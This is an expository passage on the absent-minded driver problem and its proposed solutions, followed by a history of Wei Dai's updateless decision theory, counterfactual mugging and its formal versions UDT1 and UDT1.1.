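Battigalli proposes an option between letting the agent control one action and letting her control all of them. She still plans in advance, but when she reconsiders, she can change her present action and her actions at any information sets that her plan would never reach. She expects to follow the plan at every information set it can reach, because nothing there would show her that she had departed from it. Battigalli calls a plan that survives this review "constrained time consistent."

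He illustrates the idea with a modified version of the coin problem. At the start, the agent can either take 3 and finish, or play. If she plays, she sees how a coin lands and can then stop with 2 or go on to guess how it landed. By the time she guesses, she has forgotten what she saw. She gets 5 for correctly guessing heads, 6 for correctly guessing tails and 0 for a wrong guess. Her best plan is to play, stop after heads, go on after tails and guess tails, which gives her an average of 4.

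Suppose instead that she plans to take the 3 and expects that if she did play, she would stop after either result. This plan is action-optimal, since playing would bring her only 2, but it fails Battigalli's test. Her plan never reaches the later choices, so when she considers playing she can revise them all, and she sees that she could get 4. Battigalli reasons that once she finds herself in the game, she will know she has dropped her old plan and can work out which plan replaced it.

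Battigalli's test is therefore stricter, but a plan can still pass it without being the best. The mirror image of her best plan, in which she goes on only after heads and guesses heads, is worth 3.5. After tails she would like to go on and guess tails, but she cannot change the guess because her current plan already has her guessing after heads, so she keeps to that plan. Battigalli proves that every planning-optimal policy passes his test. The driver reaches his only information set whatever he does, so for him the test is the same as action-optimality.

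Joseph Halpern proposed a different restriction, under which the driver can revise his whole policy, but only on his first visit to an information set. This is equivalent to setting the probability of being at the first exit to 1 in the original calculation, and the driver then confirms 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find this assumption hard to interpret for a driver who cannot tell the exits apart. Perhaps he reasons that if he now wants to change his plan, this must be his first opportunity, since otherwise he would have changed it earlier. But then he should also draw a conclusion when he does not want to change it. A driver who is content with his plan would have driven past the first exit on many trips, so he cannot rule out being at the second.

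| | Planning stage | What the agent can change at an exit | Probability of driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccione and Rubinstein's original calculation | Yes | The action here and at any later exit | 4/9 |
| Aumann, Hart and Perry | Yes | Only the present action | 2/3 |
| Gilboa | No | Only the present action | 2/3, if both agents behave alike |
| Battigalli | Yes | The present action, and actions the plan never reaches | 2/3 |
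| Halpern | Yes | The whole policy, but only on the first visit | 2/3 |

The driver's problem has one information set and, at the bar, a single best policy, so it is a poor way to tell these assumptions apart. The agreement on 2/3 is therefore less impressive than it looks. The assumptions give different answers in the modified coin problem and in the two-agent game.

### A trip that seems worth more on the road

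Grove and Halpern noticed a puzzle that arises even if the driver never considers changing his policy. At the bar, his best plan is worth 4/3. When he reaches an exit, as he knew he would, the same plan seems worth 1.6. He would therefore consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip while at the bar, but refuse it at an exit.

The difference arises because the better trips include more visits to exits. Out of 300 trips, he leaves at the first exit on 100 and gets nothing. On the other 200 he reaches the second exit and gets 2 on average, so the average over all trips is 4/3. Each of those 200 trips includes visits to both exits, so they account for 400 of his 500 visits, and the average over visits is 1.6. Path-based beliefs avoid this rise because they count every trip once.

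The driver can go wrong by relying on the higher figure. Suppose that at every exit someone offers him 1.5 to end the trip there. He gets 1.5 at the first exit if he always accepts, but only 4/3 on average if he always refuses and keeps to his plan. Yet a driver whose policy is to refuse can calculate at an exit that the trip is worth 1.6, and so turn down the offer. His policy is action-optimal because he would lose by accepting just once. At the bar, he would see that always accepting is better.

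In other cases the higher figure is the right one to use. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger in a car that turns off with probability 1/2 at each of two exits. He has no control over the car and cannot tell the exits apart. At the start, he assigns a probability of 1/4 to the car passing both. When he reaches an exit, it is twice as likely to be the first as the second, so the probability rises to (2/3)(1/4) + (1/3)(1/2) = 1/3. He has learned nothing, because he knew from the start that he would reach an exit.

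Now someone offers him a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, he would expect to lose $5 by buying it. At an exit, he expects to gain $3.33, so he buys. Since he will buy a ticket at every exit he reaches, the policy has these results:

| Where the car goes | Probability | Tickets | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns off at the first exit | 1/2 | 1 | −$30 |
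| Turns off at the second exit | 1/4 | 2 | −$60 |
| Passes both exits | 1/4 | 2 | +$140 |

The average is a gain of $5. A ticket bought at the first exit is as bad as one bought at the start, but a ticket bought at the second is good enough to make up for it. At the start, he would therefore refuse to buy a ticket immediately but plan to buy one at every exit. He follows this plan at the exits, even though his valuation of a ticket changes along the road.

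Aumann and colleagues add a case without absentmindedness, in which the probability of winning rises from 1/3 at the start to 1/2 at either of two information sets. These numbers arise, for example, if a passenger is equally likely to be on any of three routes. One passes only a red sign, another only a blue sign, and the winning route passes both, but the passenger forgets the first sign before he sees the second. Whichever colour he sees, he gives the winning route probability 1/2.

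The passenger does well to average over visits because he pays for a ticket, and may win, once for every exit, and these gains and losses add up. The driver gets only one payoff per trip, however many exits he passes. A probability about where one is can therefore be good for pricing tickets and still give the wrong value for the whole trip.

### Whether he controls the later choice

The replies did not resolve one disagreement. Aumann, Hart and Perry dismissed the idea that the driver could change his action at an exit where he is not present, calling it a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked in turn what process would lead him to believe that a change now is a single event and not evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. They thought that assuming no control over a later identical choice needed as much defence as assuming control.

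Both sides are partly right. The driver's action at one exit doesn't affect how he acts at the next, since he will have forgotten it. But if he reaches a new conclusion from information he will have again, he should expect to reach it again. Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that he reasons the same way at both exits, and they use this to decide which policies are stable, but not to work out what would happen if he changed his mind.

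A similar complaint applies to Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation. Their driver assumes that if he changes his policy, he will follow the new one at any later exit, but he still uses his old policy to estimate where he is. If he is at the second exit and would have reasoned to the same change at the first, then he has already made it there, and he should expect it to have affected how likely he was to get this far. The 4/9 policy depends on applying the change to later exits but not to earlier ones.

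Aumann, Hart and Perry also complained that nobody had produced an explicit scenario in which the paradox occurs. Piccione and Rubinstein compared this to asking someone to produce a barber who shaves all and only those who do not shave themselves. They had already given a scenario if one may include the way the driver reasons, but if that reasoning must follow from consistent assumptions, no scenario could contain a paradox.

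Barton Lipman, who also contributed to the symposium, held that more than one model of how a forgetful agent sees her situation can be correct. Piccione and Rubinstein agreed. They thought the usual decision tree leaves out facts that matter once memory fails, such as whether the driver remembers his plan and what would prompt him to reconsider it. They also agreed with the economist Ken Binmore that the right way to proceed would remain mysterious until theorists had satisfactory models of the players as algorithms.

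## 2009: the first version of updateless decision theory

Twelve years after the symposium on the driver, Wei Dai published a theory in which the player is an algorithm. He asks readers to imagine being the decision procedure of an AI that can read its own source code. This makes one of the symposium's disputes easier to state, because a deterministic program that runs twice on the same input gives the same output both times.

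### A coin that has already landed

The theory grew out of discussions on LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the forum in February 2009, had a "timeless decision theory" in which an agent treats its choice as the output of an abstract computation that may run in several places. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Yudkowsky's paper on it to 2010. Before the paper came out, one member complained that people kept referring to a theory that nobody else could read. Dai saw little hope that it would be published soon, so he combined ideas from the forum with some of his own. He had sent an early version of his approach to a mailing list in 2006.

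Yudkowsky's agent still updated on what it observed. In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging*, a problem in which updating is costly. Omega, an honest being that can predict what people would do, has tossed a fair coin. It tells the agent that the coin came up tails and asks her for 100 dollars. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her 10,000 dollars, but only if she would have paid after tails.

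Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, however, she gains nothing by paying. Nesov sets up the problem to exclude the other obvious reasons to pay. She hears about the game only after the toss, so she could not have signed a contract in advance to forfeit 1,000 dollars if she refused. She will never meet Omega again. The coin also lands the same way in practically all branches of a quantum universe, so she can't reason that a copy of her in another branch is collecting the prize.

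Some commenters argued that if Nesov's agent would want to be the sort of person who pays when asked, she should pay. Others replied that the coin had already landed, so paying the 100 dollars could not improve her chances. Gauthier and his critics had disagreed about the hitchhiker in much the same way. But the hitchhiker at least gets home, while Nesov's agent is 100 dollars worse off than if she had never adopted a policy of paying, so she fails Gauthier's later test.

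One commenter offered a more familiar case. A lottery firm has two tickets left at 100 dollars each, and one of them wins 10,000. You are out when the firm calls, so your neighbour buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his 100 dollars back. Most people would probably pay him, but they would also want to stay on good terms with a neighbour. And it isn't clear that he would have kept the winnings from someone who would not have repaid him. Unless he would have, the case does not show that one should pay Omega.

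Dai credited Nesov with solving this problem without updating. Dai's own post described an agent that would automatically pay.

### Programs that contain the agent

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which Dai posted on 13 August 2009, $S$ is the agent's source code. Its input $X$ is a string of bits that records everything the agent remembers and perceives, and its decision is an output string $Y$. Dai asks what would follow if $S$ returned $Y$ on input $X$ rather than some other string $Z$. The agent cannot find the right output by running $S$, because the question is what $S$ ought to be.

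To answer this, the agent needs a description of the world that includes itself. Dai treats a possible world as a program that calls $S$ as a subroutine wherever the agent makes a decision. Newcomb's problem, for example, could look like this:

```
box = 0
if Predictor(X) == "one":
    box = 1000000
if S(X) == "one":
    payoff = box
else:
    payoff = box + 1000
```

Suppose the predictor works by running $S$ itself. The program then calls $S$ twice on the same input, and if the output is "one", both calls return "one". Dai calls such effects the computational consequences of an output. To find them, we trace how the program would run with each possible output in place of the calls.

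The predictor might instead run a different program, perhaps a shorter one in another language, that always gives the same output as $S$. The world program then calls $S$ only once, but if the output of $S$ changed, the prediction would have to change too. Dai calls this wider class of effects "logical consequences". It also includes looser connections, such as a subroutine that returns only the first bit of the agent's output, or one that agrees with $S$ on only some inputs. In either version of Newcomb's problem, the agent compares payoffs of 1,000,000 and 1,000, so it takes one box.

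The agent may not know which program describes its world. Its designer therefore gives it a list of world programs $P_1, P_2, \dots$ and a utility function $U$ over their execution histories, where the history $E_i$ is the full record of what happens when $P_i$ runs. When the agent receives an input $X$, it does the following:

1. It looks inside the world programs for places where its output on $X$ makes a difference.
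2. For each possible output $Y$, it forms a probability distribution $P_Y$ over the combinations of histories that could result.
3. It returns the output with the highest expected utility under these distributions.

In symbols, the output is

$$Y^*=\arg\max_Y\sum_{E_1,E_2,\dots}P_Y(E_1,E_2,\dots)\,U(E_1,E_2,\dots)$$

The probabilities in $P_Y$ represent the agent's uncertainty about what each world program will do. Each program has only one history once the output of $S$ is settled, but the agent usually can't work that history out in full. Dai assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" subroutine for estimating these probabilities. He did not say how the subroutine would work, and the lack of a theory of logical uncertainty later became one of the main objections to his proposal. He also called the use of expected utility for this kind of uncertainty a placeholder.

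LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* likens Dai's treatment of consequences to that of evidential decision theory, because both account for the causes of the agent's choice, which causal decision theory ignores.

### Where the prior went

Nothing in the formula looks like the prior of the earlier sections. In simple cases it is part of the utility function. If the agent's preferences about one world program do not depend on what happens in another, then $U$ can take the form

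$$U(E_1,E_2,\dots)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(E_i)$$

where the weights $w_i$ are positive and add up to 1. These weights are the agent's prior over the world programs, and it never changes them.

The umbrella problem shows why it often doesn't need to. The walker can write the problem as four world programs, one for each combination of forecast and weather, weighted by their prior probabilities. Suppose her input is a forecast of rain. The two programs with a dry forecast never call $S$ on this input, so her choice doesn't affect what they contribute to expected utility, and she can ignore them. The other two give 2.5 for taking the umbrella and 0.5 for leaving it, so she takes it, as she would after updating.

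In the case of the neighbour with the present, the programs with a dry forecast do contain a call to $S$ on the input "forecast of rain", because the neighbour wants to know what she would do after that forecast, so she can no longer ignore these programs. They add 0.5 × 6 = 3 to the value of leaving the umbrella at home, raising it to 3.5, so she leaves it there. Dai's agent follows the same rule in both cases, and whether it acts like an agent who has updated depends on where the calls to $S$ occur.

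His general formula also allows preferences that no set of weights can represent. Suppose an agent cares about two world programs and wants at least one of them to end well. Improving the first then matters to the agent only if the second ends badly. Such an agent violates the sure-thing principle, and we cannot say how probable it considers either world.

Dai also proposed that the list include every mathematical structure. He took the idea from the physicist Max Tegmark, who holds that whatever exists mathematically also exists physically. The agent would then "optimize" whatever parts of mathematics depend logically on its decisions. Dai recommended this as the default because nobody can rule out Tegmark's view. He acknowledged that it requires a way to handle logical uncertainty in any area of mathematics and a way to translate vague human preferences into exact preferences over mathematical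 structures, and that nobody has either. The rest of his theory does not depend on this proposal, and a list of two programs is enough for Nesov's problem.

### Paying Omega

In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with a balance of 100 dollars, and Omega asks for payment after heads instead of tails. With shorter names than he uses, the world program is

```
balance = 100
if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "pay":
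    balance = balance - 100
if coin == "tails" and Predict(S, "heads") == "pay":
    balance = balance + 10000
```

The program runs once with each result of the toss, and the agent gives each run a weight of one half. Its input is "heads". If utility is equal to money and the prediction is always correct, its two outputs lead to these balances:

| Output on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
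|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

It therefore pays. The difference between the averages is 4,950, as in Nesov's calculation.

An agent that has updated on the coin landing heads assigns probability zero to the run with tails. Only the first column of balances is left, so it compares 0 with 100 and refuses. This is true under both causal and evidential decision theory, because once the agent knows that the coin landed heads, paying neither causes it to win the prize nor is evidence that it will. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) points out that the same knowledge makes no difference to Dai's agent, whose output still affects both runs.

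The prediction need not be perfect for the agent to pay. If it is correct with probability $r$ whichever output the agent gives, paying is worth $50+5{,}000r$ and refusing is worth $5{,}100-5{,}000r$. The agent therefore pays as long as $r$ is above 0.505. Dai leaves it to the agent's mathematical intuition to examine the prediction routine and estimate how closely the prediction follows the agent's output.

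The answer depends more heavily on which world programs the agent considers. One of Nesov's commenters invented a second being, No-mega, which gives 10,000 dollars to exactly those people who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with prior probability $p$ and otherwise plays Nesov's game. A policy of paying is worth $4{,}950(1-p)$ and a policy of refusing is worth $10{,}000p$, so paying is better only if $p$ is below about 0.33. Another commenter objected that once Omega has appeared, the chance that No-mega is involved is close to zero. But dismissing No-mega on this ground means updating on Omega's appearance, and the same reasoning could justify dismissing the branch in which the coin landed the other way.

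A commenter on Dai's post asked whose interests the prior serves. In the commenter's example, two people each write a program that will face Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and finally a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against the other's program. Neither program can read the other. If the two people would defect against each other, it seems that they should write programs that defect, even if this means adding an exception to an otherwise cooperative algorithm. The commenter suggested a rule without exceptions: the program acts as if its creator had had time to list the best output for every possible input, and gives the output listed for the input it received. Such a program pays Omega, because its creator would have wanted it to before the coin toss. Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory, which is partly fair because the rule doesn't specify how the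 creator should choose.

### An urn without Bayes' rule

Dai argues that an agent that never updates can still learn, using the example of an urn that contains five red and five white balls. Somebody draws the balls one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability $p$ that the next ball is red. It scores $\log_2 p$ if the ball is red and $\log_2(1-p)$ if it is white. All the scores are zero or negative, and a confident mistake scores lower than a hesitant one.

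There is one run of the world program for each order in which the ten balls could come out, which makes 10! = 3,628,800 runs with equal weights. The input to $S$ is the list of colours so far. Consider the input "red", which the agent receives before the second draw if the first ball was red. Half of the runs begin with a white ball and never call $S$ on this input, so they drop out. Of the other 1,814,400 runs, 806,400 continue with a red ball and 1,008,000 with a white one. The part of the total score that depends on this answer is therefore

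$$806{,}400\,\log_2 p+1{,}008{,}000\,\log_2(1-p)$$

A sum of the form $a\log_2 p+b\log_2(1-p)$ is highest at $p=a/(a+b)$, which here is 4/9. An agent using Bayes' rule would also say 4/9, since four of the nine remaining balls are red. Dai's agent never divides by the probability of its observation and never discards a run that has turned out to be false. It still arrives at the conditional probability because the runs that call $S$ on a given input are exactly those in which the agent has made that observation.

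The same calculation works for every history, and the best answer is always the share of red balls among those that remain. Dai prints a sample run in which the agent answers 0.5, 0.444, 0.375 and so on, and finishes with a score of about −7.98. It would get this score on any run, because the colours of the ten balls can come in 252 equally likely orders, and the agent's answers assign each order a probability of 1/252, whose logarithm to base 2 is about −7.98. An agent that answered 0.5 every time would score −10.

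The urn satisfies all three agreement conditions, so the result is an instance of the equivalence that Raiffa and Schlaifer proved in 1961. The example also shows that the name "updateless" can mislead, since the agent's behaviour changes with every ball and only the weights of the world programs stay the same.

### The driver gets a random number

Dai applied his theory to the driver a month later, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, where he calls this version of it UDT1. A deterministic program cannot choose at random, so he gives it random strings as inputs, $i$ at the first exit and $j$ at the second. The world program pays 0 if $S(i)$ is "exit", 4 if only $S(j)$ is "exit", and 1 if neither is. The agent looks for the outputs with the highest average payoff over all values of $i$ and $j$, and finds that it should exit on one third of its possible inputs.

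Suppose the driver rolls a die at each exit and has to decide how many of the six numbers should mean "exit". There are 36 equally likely pairs of rolls.

| Numbers that mean "exit" | Pairs worth 0 | Pairs worth 4 | Pairs worth 1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two numbers out of six is best, which matches the plan he made at the bar. Without the die, the driver's two inputs would be identical and only the first and last rows would be available, so he would drive on and sleep at the motel.

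This solution has a gap. Any two numbers will do, but the driver has to settle on the same pair however the die lands. A driver who has rolled a four needs to know whether four is in the pair. In the August 2009 post, Dai gives a rule for choosing an output for the input the agent has received, but doesn't say how the agent should coordinate this output with the ones it would give on other inputs.

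### Why Aumann, Hart and Perry did not stop at the plan

Dai reads Aumann, Hart and Perry as offering a complicated route to an answer that the driver already has. At each exit he could remember the best plan, or calculate it again, and then carry it out. Action-optimality takes more work and can also admit worse policies. Dai notes that Aumann and his colleagues never argue against the simpler solution, and he offers some guesses about why they did not adopt it:

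- It may have seemed too obvious to publish.
- It ignores the probability of being at the first exit, which intuitively ought to matter.
- They wanted to know what is rational for human beings, who might find this way of deciding alien.
- They were not thinking of an AI that can rewrite its own decision procedure.
- Aumann was a game theorist, and their solution resembles an equilibrium.
- They were trying to solve one case of inconsistency, without a whole collection of similar puzzles in front of them.

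One commenter advised him to ask them instead of guessing. Another suggested that decision theorists had already accepted that rational agents do badly in problems like Newcomb's, so one more such problem gave them no reason to redefine rationality.

Their paper gives part of the answer. In it, the driver also chooses his policy before he sets out, and he uses action-optimality only to check that policy on the road. Dai's agent does not need this check, because it has no separate point of view on the road from which it could object to the plan. Someone who thinks the driver's beliefs at the exit should guide him will still want to know why they do not.

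### What the driver believes

In the discussion under his post, Dai wrote that UDT works but is not very satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe, since it does not use the probability of being at the first exit. He was looking for a general algorithm that makes the right choices and, if possible, also makes sense of the agent's beliefs.

One commenter replied that this probability depends on how likely the driver is to drive on, so he has to choose his policy before he can calculate it and cannot use it as a reason for that choice. Once he has chosen to drive on with probability 2/3, he can calculate that he is at the first exit with probability 3/5 and use this number for bets.

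Another commenter tried to settle the belief and the policy together. If the driver uses $p$ at both exits, he is at the first exit with probability $1/(1+p)$, and his expected payoff on reaching an exit is

$$\frac{1}{1+p}\,(4p-3p^2)+\frac{p}{1+p}\,(4-3p)=\frac{8p-6p^2}{1+p}$$

This is highest when $p$ is about 0.53. One complaint against Piccione and Rubinstein's figure of 4/9 was that their driver changed his behaviour at later exits but not at earlier ones. Here the change applies to both exits, but the driver still gets a worse policy, worth 1.28 at the bar instead of 1.33.

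The commenter who made this calculation also explained what is wrong with it. It averages over visits to exits, but a trip past the first exit includes two visits and only one payoff. Multiplying by $1+p$, the average number of visits per trip, gives $8p-6p^2$, which is highest at $p=2/3$. This is exactly twice the value of the policy at the bar, because every trip that pays anything reaches both exits, so its payoff is counted twice.

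The economist Uzi Segal found a way to keep the belief in the calculation in a paper of 2000, which another commenter described. Let $Z$ be the value of being at an exit and $a$ the probability that it is the first. If the driver passes the first exit, he will soon find himself in a situation he cannot tell apart from the present one, so Segal gives it the same value $Z$:

$$Z=a\,p\,Z+(1-a)(4-3p)$$

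Putting in $a=1/(1+p)$ and solving for $Z$ gives $Z=4p-3p^2$, the formula from the bar. The driver can therefore reason from a belief about where he is and still arrive at 2/3. But the belief cancels out of the final formula, so a supporter of UDT has little reason to include it.

The method of comparing plans also works for a driver who has some idea where he is. In the same discussion, Dai imagines that a sign at each exit reads X or Y. With probability 0.49 both signs read X, with probability 0.49 both read Y, and with probability 0.02 the first reads X and the second Y. Let $p$ be the probability of driving on at a sign that reads X, and $q$ the probability of driving on at one that reads Y. The plan is worth

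$$0.49(4p-3p^2)+0.49(4q-3q^2)+0.02(4p-3pq)$$

The best values are about 0.681 for $p$ and 0.653 for $q$, which make the plan worth 1.3339, slightly more than the 1.3333 the driver could get by ignoring the signs. If he trusted the signs completely, and always drove on at X and left at Y, he would get only 0.57. Dai was correcting a commenter who had concluded that a driver with such weak evidence should ignore it. The driver can work out how best to use the evidence without estimating the probability that he is at the first exit.

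### The axiom that Dai gives up

In *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?* (November 2009), Dai discussed the standard justification for updating. He drew on Ghirardato's theorem and rejected one of the theorem's axioms, consequentialism, under which outcomes that are no longer possible must not affect a choice.

Counterfactual mugging shows how important this axiom is. Besides paying and refusing, we can imagine a third act that costs the agent 100 dollars after heads and brings no prize after tails.

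| | Balance after heads | Balance after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 100 | 100 |
| Pay | 0 | 10,100 |
| Lose 100 for nothing | 0 | 100 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers refusing to losing 100 dollars for nothing. These two acts have the same outcome after tails, so by dynamic consistency she still prefers refusing once she learns that the coin landed heads. Paying and losing 100 dollars for nothing have the same outcome after heads, so by consequentialism she is indifferent between them once she learns this, and therefore prefers refusing to paying. Dai's agent accepts dynamic consistency but rejects consequentialism, since it still counts the 10,000 dollars in the branch that did not happen.

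Giving up consequentialism makes large problems harder to solve. *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* (Galanis, 2019) describes the two axioms as the basis of backward induction and dynamic programming, which let an agent solve a large problem one piece at a time. An agent without consequentialism can still use these methods when the pieces are separate, as they are in the urn example. But to know that they are separate, it must first check every world program for calls to $S$, including programs that its observations have already ruled out.

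The theorem has little bearing on the driver. In Savage's framework he learns nothing by reaching an exit, so dynamic consistency alone requires him to keep his original ranking of policies. Dai's agent can therefore follow the plan at the exit without giving up either axiom. It has to reject consequentialism only in problems like Nesov's, where it pays for a prize it knows it will not receive.

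## 2010–2017: choosing a whole policy at once

### A game for two copies

The driver with a die gets the best result only if the same two numbers mean "exit" at both exits. In February 2010, Dai found a simpler problem in which an agent has to coordinate its outputs on different inputs, and realised that UDT1, his 2009 theory, might not solve it.

Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

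A copy that follows UDT1 and receives the input "1" has to work out what its output implies about the same program's output on the input "2". If it thinks the outputs must be the same, A and B both seem worthless, since the other copy would match either choice. If it thinks the outputs must be different, A and B both seem to be worth 10 dollars, so it may as well choose A. But the other copy reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

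Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best map from inputs to outputs. In UDT1.1, the agent ignores its input while it compares all the maps, then uses the best one to look up the output for that input.

| Map | Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | B | B | $0 |
| 3 | A | B | $10 |
| 4 | B | A | $10 |

The third and fourth maps are equally good, and the program picks whichever comes first on its list. The copy numbered 1 therefore chooses A, and the copy numbered 2 chooses B.

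This works only if both copies break the tie the same way. If one used the third map and the other the fourth, both could end up choosing A. Copies of one program share a tie-breaking rule, but programs by different authors may not. Dai claimed a fix only for agents with the same source code and preferences. One commenter imagined Omega labeling the agents with a spade and a club instead of numbers, in which case they might not even order the labels the same way. People playing the original game can hope that both will pair 1 with A and 2 with B. Without such a convention, each could toss a coin and expect 5 dollars.

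UDT1 can have difficulty even without a tie. Suppose the third map still pays each copy 10 dollars but the fourth pays only 6. UDT1.1 now has a single best map, but a UDT1 agent with the input "1" still cannot value A or B without a view about what the other copy will do.

The two versions agree when the value of a map under the prior is a sum of terms that each depend on the output for only one input. This is true of the umbrella problem, even with the neighbour, whose gift depends only on what the walker would do after a forecast of rain. But in Dai's game, the value of the output for one input depends on the output for the other.

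### McAllister's formula

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), gave exact definitions of both versions. Under UDT1.1, the expected utility of a map $f$ is

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E\in\mathcal{E}}M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

- $f$ is a map from inputs to outputs. The agent considers every map that, for all it knows, it might be carrying out.
- $E=\langle E_1,E_2,\dots\rangle$ is a list with one execution history for each world program, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all such lists.
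- $M(f,E)$ is the probability, according to the agent's mathematical intuition, that the world programs would have the histories in $E$ if the agent carried out $f$. For each $f$, these probabilities add up to 1.
- $U(E)$ is the utility of those histories taken together.

The agent finds the map $f^*$ with the highest expected utility, and on input $X$ it returns $f^*(X)$. The search doesn't depend on $X$, so the agent can run it once and remember the result.

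Dai's game has one world program, which runs the agent on "1" and on "2", and four possible histories, one for each pair of outputs. Each map from inputs to outputs leads to one history with probability 1, so if utility is the total payment to both copies, the four maps are worth 0, 0, 20 and 20. Under UDT1, the agent's intuition must assign a probability $M(X,Y,E)$ to each history $E$ given only that the output on $X$ is $Y$, which leaves the other copy's output open.

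The intuition plays a larger role in Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The history with a full box has probability 0.99 if the policy $f$ is to take one box on seeing the million, and 0.01 otherwise.

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | $EU(f)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
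| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |

Comparing whole maps quickly becomes impractical. An agent that acts once, after twenty yes-or-no observations, has $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ possible inputs. With two acts available, there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ maps to compare, whereas UDT1 would compare two outputs.

### Could a better intuition have been enough?

One reply to Dai was that UDT1 could solve his game if it had a suitable mathematical intuition. Suppose that on input "1" the agent is certain the other copy will choose B, and on input "2" it is certain the other copy will choose A. Then the copy that receives "1" chooses A, the copy that receives "2" chooses B, and both predictions are correct.

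Nesov objected that this intuition had been chosen to give the desired answer. In the same way, one could make a UDT1 agent choose the worst act in any problem. He thought mathematical intuition should be a general method for working out what a world program will do, not one its builder adjusts for each game.

The defender of UDT1 then proposed three conditions that do not mention which outputs win. First, the intuition should leave no uncertainty about the outcome. Second, the agent should get the payoff it expects. Third, the intuition should correctly predict what would happen if someone changed only one of the outputs. An agent that thinks the outputs must differ violates the second condition, because it expects 10 dollars and gets nothing. An agent that thinks they must match violates the third, because if both copies chose A, changing one output to B would make them win. In Dai's game,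 only intuitions that make the copies choose differently satisfy all three conditions. There are two such intuitions, so the copies still need to share one.

But the conditions do not guarantee the best result in other games. They require each output to be the best reply to the other, much like the test of action-optimality that Aumann, Hart and Perry used for the driver, and worse plans can also pass that test. In the version where the fourth map pays 6 dollars, suppose the agent is certain that copy 1 will choose B and copy 2 will choose A. This intuition satisfies all three conditions because either copy would get nothing if it alone changed its output, but each copy earns 6 dollars instead of 10. The defender did not expect the conditions to work in general. Nesov also questioned the demand for certainty, since an agent that cannot infer what the other copy will do should be uncertain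 about it.

### The same theory as a decision tree

cousin_it (2014), in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, showed how to express many of these problems in the language of Piccione and Rubinstein. (The name is a pseudonym of Vladimir Slepnev.) The model is an ordinary decision tree with one player, who may forget things, and the solution is the randomised policy with the highest expected utility.

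| In UDT1.1 | In the decision tree |
|---|---|
| Input | Information set |
| Run of the agent's program | Point at which the agent acts |
| Copies with the same input | Repeated visits to one information set |
| Prior weights of the world programs | Probabilities of chance moves |
| Map from inputs to outputs | Fixed policy |
| Best map | Planning-optimal policy |

Dai's game becomes a tree if one player chooses for copy 1, forgets that choice, and then chooses for copy 2. The copies act at the same time, but the order makes no difference because neither can see what the other does. Each number has its own information set, and no path passes through either set more than once, so by Isbell's result the player doesn't need to randomise. She picks the third or fourth map without any separate rule about coordinating her outputs.

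In trees like this, UDT1.1 gives the same answer as the plan the absent-minded driver makes at the bar. The post's author finds it strange that not everyone accepts that plan as the best one, and notes that the model contains nothing new. Someone who thinks the driver should reconsider at the exit will disagree with UDT1.1 for the same reason.

The model's treatment of randomness is less straightforward. In a comment on the post, Scott Garrabrant described two identical copies in identical situations who win only if they choose differently. Deterministic programs would always choose the same thing and lose, while copies that can each toss a coin would win half the time. Garrabrant thought that which model fits a real agent is an empirical question, and he did not know which fits humans. The tree can include a random device, as it did when Dai gave the driver random strings.

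### What the tree leaves out

Whoever draws a decision tree has to know where the agent's choices matter. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the tree must show the box being filled after a point at which the agent acts, even though the box is actually filled before the agent has acted. The tree therefore already contains the connections that UDT1.1 is supposed to discover from the world programs.

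cousin_it models counterfactual mugging by adding a decision point for Omega's simulation of the agent. If the simulation and the real agent have the same input, their decision points belong to one information set and the best policy is to pay. Some readers accept this model, but others think it raises confusing questions about what the agent has observed. If the agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation, she hasn't learned how the coin landed.

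Omega could also replace the coin with a distant digit of pi, paying out if it is odd and asking for money if it is even. A tree can give each branch a probability of 1/2 and recommend paying. But one of the branches is mathematically impossible, and it is unclear what would happen in that branch if the agent calculated the digit. When a commenter drew a tree for this problem, cousin_it agreed that it gave the right answer but said it did not explain what a prior over mathematical facts is.

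A related difficulty arises when the agent in Newcomb's problem has more computing power than the predictor and can work out its guess. If she treats the guess as settled and takes both boxes, a predictor that foresees this will leave the second box empty. According to the post, the tree model cannot represent this problem because the problem is entirely about what the agent should do with the results of her calculations.

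Slepnev had earlier given UDT a mathematical form that makes the missing step explicit. As Benson-Tilsen (2014) describes it, an agent program $A$ lives in a deterministic universe $U$ whose program it knows. It searches for proofs, in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, of statements of the form

$$A(U)=a\;\rightarrow\;U(A)=u$$

which mean that if the agent does $a$, the utility is $u$. It can then compare acts by the utilities it has proved for them.

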